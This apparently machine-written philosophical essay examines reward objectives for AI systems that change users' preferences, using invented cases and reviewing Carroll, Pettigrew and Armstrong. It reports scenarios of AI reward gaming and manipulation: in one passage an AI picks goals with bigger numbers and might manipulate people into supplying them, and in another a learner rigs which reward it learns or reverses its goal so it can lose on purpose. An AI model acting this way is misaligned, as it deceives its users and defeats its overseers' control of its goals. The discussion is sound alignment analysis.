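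The other problem is double counting. Natural Bob's −100 also covers steps that he would enjoy as influenced Bob, so it may already reflect how much he thinks a future conspiracy theorist's happiness should count. If so, a designer who gives influenced Bob a separate weight overrides that judgment. Carroll and colleagues report that Paul, who reviewed Pettigrew's book in 2022, did not find the proposal convincing.

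The result also depends on which selves are counted. The calculation above included both Bobs whatever the system did. In Pettigrew's version, as Goldstein presents it, the average for each option covers only the present and future selves that the person will have if he takes it. Under constant inaction, Bob is natural throughout and the average total over three steps is 30. Under constant influence, he is natural for one step and influenced for two. Giving his selves "equal weights" could then mean counting each step once or each frame of mind once. If each step counts as a separate self, the average is (−300 + 300 + 300) / 3 = 100, and influence scores higher. If each frame of mind counts once, the average is (−300 + 300) / 2 = 0, and inaction scores higher.

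### A common scale for different selves

Averages also require a common scale. Dividing influenced Bob's numbers by ten reverses the result of the equally weighted average, as it did for the sum of the two Bobs' totals. Each step of influence now scores (−110 + 20) / 2 = −45, so the system leaves Bob alone. Dividing influenced Bob's weight by ten would have the same effect on the comparison as dividing his scores by ten. A weight therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the scale, and a designer who dislikes the result can change either one.

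Goldstein's paper on AI systems that let people change their goals shows that the choice between goals can depend on how large a number each goal assigns to outcomes. The "selves" here are the system's present and future goals, and the AI chooses the option with the higher average value across the two. Suppose an AI that values each paperclip at 1 has made 500. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more, for a value of 1,000. If it switches to a goal that values each staple at 10, it will make 500 staples. That outcome is worth 500 by the present goal and 5,000 by the future goal, an average of 2,750, so the AI switches. If the new goal valued each staple at 1, the average would be 500 and the AI would keep its old goal. Goldstein recognises the danger that such an AI would manipulate people into giving it goals that assign bigger numbers.

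One response is to stretch or shrink each self's scores to a standard range. If the two actions are then one point apart for each Bob, every step of influence lowers natural Bob's score by 1 and raises influenced Bob's by 1, so equal weights produce a tie. Standardising the range assumes that no self cares more about the outcome than any other. That seems false for many pairs of selves, such as a person in agony and the same person mildly bored. Observing people's choices can't supply the scale either, because a self would make the same choices, even between gambles, whatever the scale of its scores.

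Real-time reward needs a common zero point as well as a common unit. In the earlier case where both selves prefer inaction, the first self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the second scores them at 25 and 20. Over two steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person once and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25, so influence wins. Subtracting 20 from both of the second self's scores doesn't change how strongly it prefers inaction, but influence followed by inaction then earns only 0 + 5 = 5, so inaction wins.

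A weighted average over a fixed list of selves does not have this problem, because adding a constant to one self's scores changes every policy's total by the same amount. Constrained real-time reward also avoids it, because every permitted policy gives each self the same expected number of steps. Both still need a common unit for the selves' scores. Initial and privileged reward need neither a common unit nor a common zero point, because they use only one self's scores, but they therefore ignore the other selves.

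### Whether correct numbers would settle the matter

Defenders of real-time reward can reply that, if the numbers are right, a step as a contented conspiracy theorist is worth 100 to Bob, on the same scale on which he loses 100 in his first step. They can conclude that conversion gives him a better life, and that anyone who disagrees either doubts the numbers or dislikes conspiracy theorists.

Carroll and colleagues answer that this defence makes two contested assumptions. The first is that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments. Temkin (2009) argues that this additive approach is often deeply implausible. It implies that a life of barely pleasant moments could, if it were long enough, outscore any life of ordinary length, however good. Many people also care about the order of events, and think that recovering from a delusion makes a better story than sinking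 into one, even if the moments add up to the same total. This is a fair objection to real-time reward, but it gives little reason to prefer another objective in the table, because all of them add up scores over steps except the myopic one, which considers a single step at a time. Carroll and colleagues say that they implicitly accept additivity themselves.

The second assumption is that scores from different selves are comparable. Even if comparing them makes sense in principle, the designer must trust her method of learning preferences to compare them correctly. Existing methods have trouble inferring what even one person wants at one time.

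The score natural Bob must give the first step to prevent his conversion depends on how far ahead the system plans. To block conversion over three steps, he must score his first step of conspiracy content below −170. Over ten steps he needs a score below −800, and over a hundred steps, below −8,900. The event is the same in each case, so a score that changes with the planning horizon no longer describes how bad the event is. A defender therefore cannot assume that natural Bob's score would be low enough if conversion were truly bad for him. If he lowers it just to block conversion, he adds to the contest of inflated scores that never settles, and Carroll and colleagues point out that even preventing such strategic reporting would be difficult.

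Honest reports would stop the contest, but someone would still have to decide what the reports should measure. Natural Bob gives −100 to steps that he knows he would enjoy as influenced Bob, so his scores don't measure enjoyment. If the designer asks for enjoyment instead, only the self present at each step has any to report, which leads almost directly to real-time reward. Natural Bob's objection is then missing from the data because the designer chose not to ask for it.

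## Two cases with the same structure and different verdicts

The objectives in the last section use Bob's scores, the order in which his selves occur and the probabilities of moving between them. None of them uses the fact that influenced Bob believes in conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues examine what this leaves out by keeping the mathematics of Bob's case and changing the story.

### Diana and her personal trainer

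Diana is on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised at the next step, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but energised Diana wants them even for times when she is tired, although she knows she won't want them then. Her two selves have the same scores as Bob's.

| | Bob | Diana |
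|---|---|---|
| Self at the start, and after a step of inaction | Natural Bob | Tired Diana |
| Self after a step of influence | Influenced Bob | Energised Diana |
| Influence | Showing him conspiracy content | Nudging her to work out |
| Scores of the starting self | Inaction 10, influence −100 | Inaction 10, influence −100 |
| Scores of the other self | Inaction −100, influence 100 | Inaction −100, influence 100 |

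Changing the names turns one case into the other. Yet many people would react differently to them. Someone might say that energised Diana is her "higher self" and that the trainer should listen to her, but few people would say this of Bob the conspiracy theorist. The argument against structural rules is as follows:

1. A structurally neutral rule recommends the same behaviour in any two cases with the same formal structure.
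2. Bob's case and Diana's case have the same formal structure.
3. The right behaviour towards Bob differs from the right behaviour towards Diana.
4. Therefore no structurally neutral rule recommends the right behaviour in both cases.

Premise 1 is the definition of structural neutrality, and the eight objectives of Carroll and colleagues also fit it. Over three steps, real-time and final reward influence both people. Initial, myopic, natural-shifts and constrained real-time reward leave both alone, as does the unanimity rule. Privileged reward can leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but only if the designer picks the starting self as the judge in his case and the other self in hers, and the numbers provide no basis for that choice. The argument also applies to a rule that declares a tie, because such a rule permits the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

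Premise 2 holds because Carroll and colleagues gave both people the same numbers. A tired person may not mind a nudge as much as natural Bob minds conspiracy content, so suppose that tired Diana instead gave 1 to being left alone and −10 to a nudge. Multiplying both scores by ten restores Bob's figures, and this changes nothing of substance unless scores from different selves share a scale. With one state of the world and two actions, each self has only two scores, and we can stretch and shift any such pair into any other pair with the same order. So a rule that never compares selves can't distinguish mild annoyance from horror. A rule that does compare them could, but the argument against it still applies if there is even one pair of people with equally strong feelings. Carroll and colleagues think it quite plausible that a method for learning preferences would return the same or very similar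 numbers for cases like Bob's and Diana's.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Carroll and colleagues assume "for the sake of argument" that natural Bob and energised Diana are the right judges, but their labels for each policy don't support this. They call leaving Bob alone desirable and converting him undesirable. They call leaving Diana alone roughly acceptable and nudging her hard to assess, because they worry that the nudge is paternalistic and that Diana may be right not to want to be bothered. By these labels, a rule that leaves both people alone does acceptably well in both cases, and five of the eight objectives do that.

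So someone who would leave Diana on the couch can accept premises 1 and 2 and keep a structural rule. This position is easy to hold because Diana loses little by missing a workout. To test it, we need a case in which the person loses much more through inaction.

### When leaving people alone is costly

Erin and Frank are two invented people. Erin has a severe psychiatric illness that comes back whenever she misses a dose of her medicine. While she is ill, she refuses treatment and hates being pressed by her assistant to accept it. If the assistant persuades her to take a dose, she is well at the next step. When well, she is glad of every dose and wants the assistant to persuade her whenever she is ill.

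Frank's assistant can persuade him to attend a cult meeting. Frank initially wants nothing to do with the cult, but after a meeting he is a devoted member at the next step. His devotion wears off whenever he misses a meeting. While he is devoted, he is glad of every meeting and wants the assistant to persuade him to go whenever his devotion has lapsed.

Both people start out refusing, and both give Bob's scores. We can also suppose the two assistants are equally persistent and honest, so the difference doesn't lie in how they persuade. Real illnesses and cults don't follow this timetable, but the simplification is the same for both people.

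Many people would want the assistant to persuade Erin and leave Frank alone. If they are right, premise 3 is true of this pair and no structural rule handles both cases correctly. Under such a rule, the assistant either influences both people and recruits Frank into a cult, or leaves both alone and Erin stays ill, step after step, although she would object strongly if she were well.

Someone could still consistently hold that an assistant should never press people to do what they currently reject, and so should do nothing in both cases. People disagree about treating patients who refuse. But this view needs a defence, and the obvious defences rest on values. One is that the refusal of the person who is present should be decisive. When Erin is well, she can reply that a refusal caused by her illness doesn't represent her. Another is that it is worse for an assistant to cause harm than to fail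 to prevent it, a familiar and disputed position in ethics.

A defender might instead argue for caution because designers will sometimes mistake someone like Frank for someone like Erin. That is a good reason for restraint in practice, but it requires a judgment about how many people like Erin should go untreated to save one person like Frank from recruitment. The argument is also weaker within the model, where the designer knows every score and probability.

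Leaving both people alone is therefore structurally neutral and impartial between the stories, but the reasons for it are not neutral, because they rest on contested values. Recovered Erin, who is affected by the rule, could reasonably reject those reasons. The same is true of the rule of influencing both people, since ordinary Frank could reject any case for that rule.

### Giving the objective more to work with

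An engineer might again propose including the person's frame of mind in the state of the world. The two cases still match, because "Frank at home, devoted" now corresponds to "Erin at home, well". The designer still has to decide whose evaluation to use. If she scores each step by the frame of mind at its start, the objective is real-time reward. Over three steps, it persuades both Erin and Frank every time. Carroll and colleagues call it arbitrary to ignore the frame of mind at the end of the step. The designer could instead enter numbers that lead to treatment for Erin and no cult for Frank, but then she decides both verdicts herself.

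She might also want an objective that depends on the whole history. By the theorem in the first section, any such objective U has an equivalent ordinary decision problem with a single reward function.

But the theorem works equally well for objectives that recommend opposite things. Let U₁ count the steps on which the assistant persuades the person, and let U₂ count the steps on which it doesn't. Over three steps, constant persuasion scores 3 under U₁ and 0 under U₂, while constant inaction scores 0 under U₁ and 3 under U₂. The theorem turns U₁ into a decision problem whose best policy recruits Frank, and U₂ into one whose best policy leaves Erin ill. The designer has to choose U before she can apply the theorem, and she makes the value judgment in that choice.

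A third objective, U₃, could count persuasion in Erin's histories and inaction in Frank's, which would give the verdicts that many people want. It also shows that Carroll and colleagues overstate one claim. They imagine a combined problem that starts at random with either Bob's case or Diana's, and say that any U must lead to incorrect behaviour in at least one. But a function on histories can refer to Bob's selves and Diana's selves separately and reward different behaviour for each. The claim is true only if U has to treat matching histories alike, which seems to be what they mean when they speak elsewhere of a "generic" notion of optimality.

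Carroll and colleagues accept that designers can easily tailor an objective to simple examples. They are more concerned about open-ended settings such as social media, where any choice of content will influence the user. A designer in that setting would have to decide whether the system should push people towards or away from particular hobbies, travel interests and political parties. She can't write a separate clause for every case, so she needs a general rule and has to hope it gives acceptable results in cases she didn't foresee.

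### Describing the cases more fully

One could object that the model leaves out too much, and that any description is defective if it omits that Erin is ill and Frank is joining a cult. Carroll and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that designers would find it very hard to include everything that matters, and especially hard to get people to express it all as scores.

This answer is about practice, and the objector still has a good point in principle. If Erin and Frank deserve different treatment, some fact about them explains why, and a full enough description would include it. The argument from matching cases therefore can't rule out a correct rule that uses richer descriptions.

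But adding facts to the description doesn't determine how they should count. Suppose the designer adds a variable that equals 1 if an illness is causing the refusal and 0 if it isn't. A rule can now treat Erin and Frank differently, but someone has to specify that a value of 1 makes a refusal count for less. With the opposite specification, a rule using the same variable would leave Erin ill and recruit Frank.

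The extra detail might change the formal structure enough for a rule to separate the two cases. When Erin is well, for example, she can work, travel and see her friends, while the cult may cut Frank off from most of what he used to do. A rule that favours influence that leaves people with more options would separate the cases without mentioning illness or cults. However, this rule is not neutral, because it is based on the judgement that keeping options open is good. It would also give the wrong verdict for people who are glad to have narrowed their options by becoming parents or taking religious vows.

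The role-based standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour would add a different kind of information. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, and more specialised systems would follow standards for their particular tasks. This could explain why Diana's case seems different from Bob's, since nudging reluctant people is part of a personal trainer's job, but converting readers to conspiracy theories isn't part of a news feed's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues openly say that the values should come from standards that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on.

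### Appealing to what people truly want

A more traditional response is that Erin's refusal doesn't express her true preferences. Under Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952), we evaluate things as an ideally placed judge would. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) appeals to what people would want if, among other things, they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Yudkowsky was writing about the shared wishes of humanity, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same thinking applies to one person. Presumably, an idealised Erin would accept treatment and an idealised Frank would stay away from the cult.

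These answers are plausible, but they depend on how we describe the ideal. Carroll and colleagues quote a summary by the philosopher Richard Brandt, in which ideal observers are fully informed, impartial, calm and "otherwise normal". If a designer counts both Erin's illness and Frank's devotion as abnormal, her reading of "normal" settles both cases. Yudkowsky's version doesn't use the word, but its result may depend on which self the designer starts from. Ordinary Frank may wish to be more independent, while devoted Frank wishes to be more devoted. If each became more like the person he wishes to be, the two could become less alike.

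The designer also needs a way to find out what the idealised person wants, and Carroll and colleagues consider two. She could put the person into the ideal condition and ask, but nobody can reach that condition. Firth's observer, for example, must be omniscient. She could instead start from what the person says and does now and correct for mistakes, but then she needs to know which choices are mistakes.

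Observing more behaviour won't settle this. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that a preference for simpler models of human decision-making can't rule out even absurd interpretations, such as that people act to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. Diana's evening on the couch could mean that she wants to rest and is doing so, or that she wants to exercise and is failing to. The designer has to assume which of Diana's choices reflect her wishes and which are lapses, and this assumption largely determines whether the trainer should nudge her.

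Carroll and colleagues use a person's "true reward function" to mean what she would want the system to optimise across all her different selves. They point out that this function exists only if there is a correct choice of U, and they doubt that there is one. So anyone who appeals to true preferences to show that there is a correct objective is assuming what they need to prove.

### Learning the verdict from people

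The designer could stop looking for a theory and train the system on people's judgments about which influence is acceptable. The result depends on whom she asks and when. Erin and Frank will both call the influence unacceptable if the system asks them before it persuades them, and acceptable if it asks them afterwards.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of problem for systems that learn what to maximise while they are acting. Its main example is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. The banker's goal is easier to achieve, so it yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child can secure the easier goal by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning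 process *riggable*, because the learner's actions affect which goal it can expect to learn. An assistant that chooses when to ask Erin or Frank for approval is in the same position as the child.

A process is *unriggable* if the learner's actions don't change the reward function it expects to learn on average. This is not enough to prevent manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

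Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the system can discover but not change. If the child's parents are certain to agree, for example, asking either of them just reveals what both think. In general, the probability that the system should give to a reward function R, after a history of observations h, is

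P(R | h, η, ξ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

Here μ is a possible environment and Σ_μ is the sum over all of them. The distribution ξ gives the system's initial probability for each environment, and P(μ | h, ξ) is the updated probability after the observations. The rule η gives how likely each reward function is to be the right one in each environment.

Observations can change the system's estimate of which environment it is in, but they can't supply η, because η determines what the observations imply about the right goal. To handle Erin as many people would like, η would have to include something like "if an illness is causing the refusal, use the scores she gives when she is well". To handle Frank, it would need a clause that disregards devotion produced by a cult. These clauses contain the value input. A designer could try to learn η from further data, but she would need another rule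 for interpreting those data.

Armstrong and colleagues also present a "counterfactual" method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The obvious version for Erin and Frank would use the answers they would have given if the assistant had done nothing. Those answers come from ill Erin and ordinary Frank, so the assistant would leave both alone. This prevents the assistant from manufacturing approval, but it brings back the rule of inaction and the values needed to defend it.

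The most practical version of the proposal is probably for a designer to describe cases like Erin's and Frank's to a panel of other people and train the system to predict the panel's verdicts. The panel would hear the stories as well as the numbers, so it could easily tell the cases apart. But the panel's verdicts are value inputs, and somebody has to decide who sits on the panel and what to do when its members disagree.

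The panel may also change its mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests weighting people's answers differently when their moral preferences have changed legitimately, and using methods that are robust to noise when the answers vary at random. A developer must know which kind of change has occurred before she can choose a technique, so she needs a view about legitimacy before training starts. Learning from people may well produce better behaviour than a formula that ignores the stories, but it relies on other people's judgments about values.

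### How strong a conclusion follows

Anyone who would treat Erin and Frank differently has to accept the middle claim, that no rule using only the formal structure can be right in every case. The cases of Bob and Diana aren't enough to establish it, since one can reasonably leave both of them alone. People who would also leave both Erin and Frank alone can reject the middle claim, but they have to defend inaction with a value that Erin disputes when she is well.

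The argument covers only rules that depend only on the structure of the model, so it doesn't establish the strong claim that every formal objective needs a value input before it can give a verdict. Fuller descriptions can distinguish cases that the model treats as identical. The five replies considered here all failed because someone still had to supply a disputable value, whether in the choice of U, the meaning of "normal" or the rule η. Their failure is evidence for the strong claim, but not proof of it.

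*Constructive Alignment* states that alignment is underdetermined without assumptions about which evolving preferences should count. The claim fits Bob, Diana, Erin and Frank, each of whom has selves that rank the options in opposite orders. It is less obviously true of a person whose selves would all prefer the same action to inaction, because the system could then take that action without choosing between the selves.

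## Unanimity among selves: when it gives an answer and when it is silent

The unanimity rule permits departures from inaction only when no self objects, and it requires few of the inputs that made the other objectives contestable. Each self compares the proposed policy with inaction using its own scores, so the designer doesn't have to weight the selves. She doesn't need a common scale, because the rule never compares one self's scores with another's. She also doesn't need a list of good preferences, since a conspiracy theorist's agreement counts as much as anyone else's.

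Carroll and colleagues took the idea partly from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if nobody in it would do better by walking away. In their version, the parties are one person's selves, and walking away means the system does nothing.

### Asking a person before and after a nudge

The rule also grew out of the debate about nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the practice, proposed that a government may nudge people who would assent afterwards if they had time to reflect, all the relevant information and no cognitive biases. Carroll and colleagues attribute a similar test to L. A. Paul and Sunstein (2019), who count a nudge as legitimate if it leaves the person better off "as judged by themselves". Such tests are attractive because officials can use them to help people choose better without deciding what is good for them.

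In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), a Cardiff University blog post, Pettigrew explains what is wrong with asking people only afterwards whether they assent to a nudge. Suppose he wants to stay child-free and the government nudges him into adopting. Once he is a parent, he will greatly value raising this child, so he will assent. Time and information won't change his answer, because the nudge changed his values and left no mistake to correct. Even a long campaign of subliminal messages or emotional blackmail could pass a test that asks only afterwards.

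The obvious repair is to ask the person both before and after the nudge. Child-free Pettigrew would refuse, so the adoption nudge now fails the test. Officials couldn't ask in advance, since many nudges work only on people who don't notice them, but the original test was an idealisation too.

Pettigrew then describes a case that passes both times and still seems wrong to him. The numbers below are invented to fit his description.

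| | Value of life as a parent | Value of life without children |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice, and later if he stays child-free | 10 | 9 |
| After becoming a parent | 2 | 1 |

He prefers parenthood at both times, so he would welcome the nudge at both. But the nudge takes him from a life he would have valued at 9 to one he values at 2.

The unanimity rule also permits this nudge. It compares 10 with 9 and 2 with 1, but not 9 with 2. Anyone who thinks the nudge is a mistake has to believe that the two selves' scores share a scale, and that the parent's low score counts against an option both selves prefer. The earlier case was the reverse, since both selves preferred inaction and real-time reward overrode them to reach a self with higher scores. It seemed right to respect their agreement there, but anyone who does so on principle should also accept the nudge into a disappointing parenthood,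 which is harder. So the rule rests on a contestable judgment even when the selves agree, because it treats their agreement as decisive however badly one of them fares.

Carroll and colleagues present their rule as a generalisation of the before-and-after test to policies with many steps, but they also change whose evaluation counts. They note that in Pettigrew's 2022 version the person judges the nudge by "global" utility, the weighted average of the values held at different times. If natural Bob and influenced Bob both weighted their two sets of scores equally, each step of conspiracy content would add 45 points of global utility, and Bob's conversion would pass the test both before and after. Under the unanimity rule, natural Bob uses only his own scores, so he loses 110 points per step and refuses.

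### The rule for whole policies

A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every self θ in Θ,

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing at every step. In words, every self expects the policy to be at least as good as inaction. Inaction itself always passes, so this condition alone would let the system do nothing even when every self wanted something better.

Carroll and colleagues therefore add *Pareto efficiency*. An unambiguously desirable policy π is efficient if no other unambiguously desirable policy π′ satisfies

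EU_θ(π′) ≥ EU_θ(π) for every θ, and EU_θ(π′) > EU_θ(π) for at least one θ.

In words, the system can't make any self better off without making another worse off. The full rule, ParetoUD, accepts any policy that meets both conditions.

The rule can also be written as a maximisation. A policy gets one point if it is efficient and one for each self that finds it at least as good as inaction. Some policy always gets every available point, so a policy that any self ranks below inaction never has the highest score, even if all the other selves prefer it to inaction.

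Carroll and colleagues say that the rule guarantees no harm to any self, but the guarantee covers only expected scores. The coin toss described earlier passes the rule because each of the two selves expects to gain a point, yet whichever way the coin lands, one of them ends up a point worse off than under inaction. A stricter rule could forbid any risk of loss to any self, but it would permit very little, because most useful actions carry some such risk.

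### Taylor's choice of career

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the rule with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can convince Taylor to take up either career, or do nothing and leave Taylor undecided. The system makes one decision, and Taylor's three possible selves rank its results.

| Self | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | Cook and teacher, tied | – | Staying stuck |
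| Taylor the cook | Cook | Teacher | Staying stuck |
| Taylor the teacher | Teacher | Cook | Staying stuck |

The case is normatively ambiguous because Taylor's cook and teacher selves have different favourites. But all three selves prefer either career to staying stuck, so both careers are unambiguously desirable and inaction is not efficient. Neither career is better than the other for every self, because the cook and the teacher would each be worse off in the other's career. The system may therefore convince Taylor to take up either career, or toss a coin between them, but it may not leave Taylor stuck.

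The rule doesn't determine which career to recommend. Carroll and colleagues would break the tie arbitrarily, though they suggest that future researchers could find a fairer way to share the gains among the selves. Judging whether a division is fair will often require a common scale, which the rule was meant to avoid. But if the rule leaves ties open, a company that sells cookery courses could always break them in favour of cooking and still comply.

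Pushing Taylor at all may also be open to objection. The Uehiro Centre's *nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) considers someone whom a nudge steers into one career, such as law, over another. If the person were merely indifferent between the two, a slightly better salary in one would settle the choice. Often it doesn't, which suggests that their preferences are incomplete. People settle such hard choices by deciding how to weigh their values or what kind of person to be, and the post calls the freedom to do this "formative autonomy". A nudge may instead let someone "drift" into a career.

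If this is right, the system could wrong Taylor even though every self prefers the result. The model can't represent incomplete preferences, so it treats stuck Taylor's difficulty as a tie. The scores could still reflect Taylor's complaint, since a reward function evaluates the system's actions as well as their results. If stuck Taylor disliked being talked into a career more than staying stuck, the rule would recommend doing nothing. So the verdict may depend on whether the designer asks about being a cook or about being persuaded to become one.

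### How one self can block everything

The rule has nothing to offer beyond inaction in Bob's case. If the system shows him conspiracy content on k of H steps, natural Bob's total is

10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k.

Inaction gives natural Bob 10H, and each step of influence lowers his score by 110 points against that baseline, so only k = 0 passes. Influenced Bob gains 200k, but that doesn't affect whether natural Bob agrees. Choosing at random doesn't help, because natural Bob then loses 110 times the expected number of influence steps. The result is the same if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, since natural Bob's scores count either way. The system leaves Bob alone and he returns to his natural state, so the rule avoids the lock-in that initial reward produced.

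Inaction is also the only policy that passes whenever some self θ strictly prefers it to every alternative, meaning EU_θ(π) < EU_θ(π_noop) for every other policy π. Neither the other selves' scores nor the size of the objection matters. Natural Bob could block the content even if it lowered his score by a hundredth of a point and raised influenced Bob's by a million. A designer who refuses to put the selves on a common scale has no grounds for calling natural Bob's loss trivial.

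The veto also works in only one direction, because actions are compared with inaction. Erin when ill can block treatment, but Erin when well can't block being left ill.

Unanimity can also be silent even when each self would accept some action. Suppose inaction gives two selves 0 each, action A gives them 1 and −3, and action B gives them −3 and 1. The first self would accept only A and the second only B, so neither action passes. A coin toss between A and B gives each self −1 on average, which is worse than inaction.

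The unanimity condition is likely to give no answer because it is so demanding. A policy is unambiguously desirable exactly when it does at least as well as inaction under every possible weighting of the selves, including those that give one self all the weight. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose weights. For Bob, inaction does better whenever natural Bob has more than about 65% of the weight, so influencing him is not unambiguously desirable.

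Carroll and colleagues worked out what each of their eight objectives recommends in five invented cases. The results for the unanimity rule follow.

| Case | Recommendation | Who blocks the alternative | Label given by Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and conspiracy content | Inaction | Natural Bob | Desirable |
| Derek and poetry | Inaction | Derek the poet | Desirable |
| Clickbait or real news | Real news, which they treat as the default | The disillusioned reader | Desirable |
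| Diana and her trainer | Inaction | Tired Diana | Roughly acceptable |
| Charlie and his water intake | Influence | Nobody | Hard to assess |

The rule recommends inaction, or the content treated as inaction, in four of the five cases. Only this rule and constrained real-time reward are never labelled "undesirable", and constrained real-time reward recommends inaction in all five. Several of the rule's vetoes are welcome. For example, few people want an assistant to make Derek a miserable poet. Carroll and colleagues built these cases to expose the weaknesses of different objectives, so four out of five isn't an estimate of how often the rule would be silent with real users. But they expect inaction to be the only acceptable policy in many domains, and doubt that developers would want to use the rule in practice. They suggest asking whether to build the system at all when no action is unambiguously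 good.

### Useful services can buy off a veto

The unanimity rule gives an answer more often when a system does more for its user, but this is not always reassuring. The rule compares whole policies, so a policy can leave a self better off overall even if one of its actions harms that self. Suppose Bob's assistant can also handle his paperwork, with or without showing him conspiracy content, and that handling it adds 50 points per step to both selves' scores.

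| Policy over three steps | Natural Bob's gain over inaction | Influenced Bob's gain over inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork only | 150 | 150 |
| Paperwork and one conspiracy item | 40 | 350 |
| Paperwork and two conspiracy items | −70 | 550 |

The middle policy passes, because natural Bob is still better off than he would be with no assistant. It is also efficient, because removing the conspiracy item would make influenced Bob worse off. So the rule permits the assistant to show Bob content that natural Bob hates, as long as it also does enough paperwork for him. Over ten steps, it could show him four such items.

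A designer could try to prevent this by requiring unanimity on each action separately, but then a self could block a small inconvenience that leads to a large benefit for everyone, including that self. The designer would also have to decide what counts as a separate action, and the paperwork and the conspiracy item might arrive in the same message.

### Settling for less than full agreement

Near-unanimity is less demanding than unanimity, but it can't help Bob, who has only two selves. If the rule ignored one objection, influenced Bob's approval would be enough to permit constant influence.

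With more selves, near-unanimity can fail to give a consistent ranking. Suppose four selves rank four policies as follows.

| Self | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |
| 4 | D, A, B, C |

Three of the four selves prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A. If agreement among three selves makes one policy better than another, each of the four policies is worse than another. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) proves that even a very limited extension of the Pareto principle to almost unanimous agreement can produce cycles. The paper is about different people, but the cycle above uses only rankings, so it can arise among selves too. A designer can avoid cycles by comparing each policy only with inaction, but she then has a list of permitted policies with no ranking of them,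 and she still has to decide how many objections to ignore.

Social choice theorists know this problem from Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that when there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. These include the Pareto condition, that the group must prefer whatever everyone prefers, and the condition that no individual dictates the result. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) applies Arrow's conditions to the conflicting social influences that shape one person's preferences. On this account, a person either is a fanatic devoted to one influence or reaches some compromise among them. The unanimity rule meets the Pareto condition and has no dictator, but it avoids Arrow's result only because it doesn't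 rank every pair of policies.

### Unambiguous choice in welfare economics

Economists face a similar problem when they want to judge a person's welfare by her choices and her choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a criterion that resembles unanimity among selves. They separate the options a person faces from the "ancillary conditions" of the choice, such as when she chooses or which option is the default. These conditions may affect what she picks, but a planner wouldn't treat them as relevant to her welfare. Option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written xP\*y, if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

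If we treat Taylor's selves as conditions of choice, Bernheim and Rangel's relation gives almost the same answer as the unanimity rule. No self chooses to stay stuck when a career is available, so both careers rank above staying stuck, but the relation doesn't rank the careers against each other. For Bob, it doesn't rank inaction against influence, because each self chooses differently. Bernheim and Rangel would leave that comparison unresolved, whereas the unanimity rule recommends doing nothing when there is no ranking. Using the rule therefore requires a reason to favour inaction that their relation doesn't require.

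Unlike near-unanimity, the relation never produces a cycle. Suppose that xP\*y, yP\*z and zP\*x, and that the person has all three options. She can't choose y when x is available, z when y is available, or x when z is available, so she can't choose anything. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something from a finite set of options, so the cycle is impossible. They also show that no other criterion can make more comparisons without sometimes overruling the person's choices.

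The relation is often coarse, because one contrary choice under any condition removes a comparison. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a person who picks x over y at the moment of consumption but y over x the day before. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation hadn't yet distorted it, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel think choices alone can't settle this dispute, and their relation leaves x and y unranked.

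Selves can disagree in this way even without a dramatic change in values. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats a person who spreads consumption over several periods as a series of selves, one for each period. Suppose the self in period 1 gives consumption in periods 1, 2 and 3 the weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81, because it cares a little less about later periods. The self in period 3 would agree about every plan only if its weights were in the same proportions. If it gave period 3 a weight of 1, it would have to give period 2 about 1.11 and period 1 about 1.23. It would then value past consumption more than present consumption, and the most distant past most of all. Few people feel this way, so the selves conflict and the Pareto criterion can't compare every pair of plans. Applying the criterion also requires assumptions about how the selves evaluate past consumption, which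 they can no longer change.

In such cases, economists commonly use "long-run utility" instead. It removes the extra weight each self gives to its own present, so it can rank all the plans, but only because somebody has decided that this extra weight shouldn't count.

Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to refine their relation by first discarding suspect choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the person. They recognise that some such step may be essential, because people's choices across every conceivable situation might conflict so much that they offer almost no guidance. They want analysts to justify each deletion rigorously.

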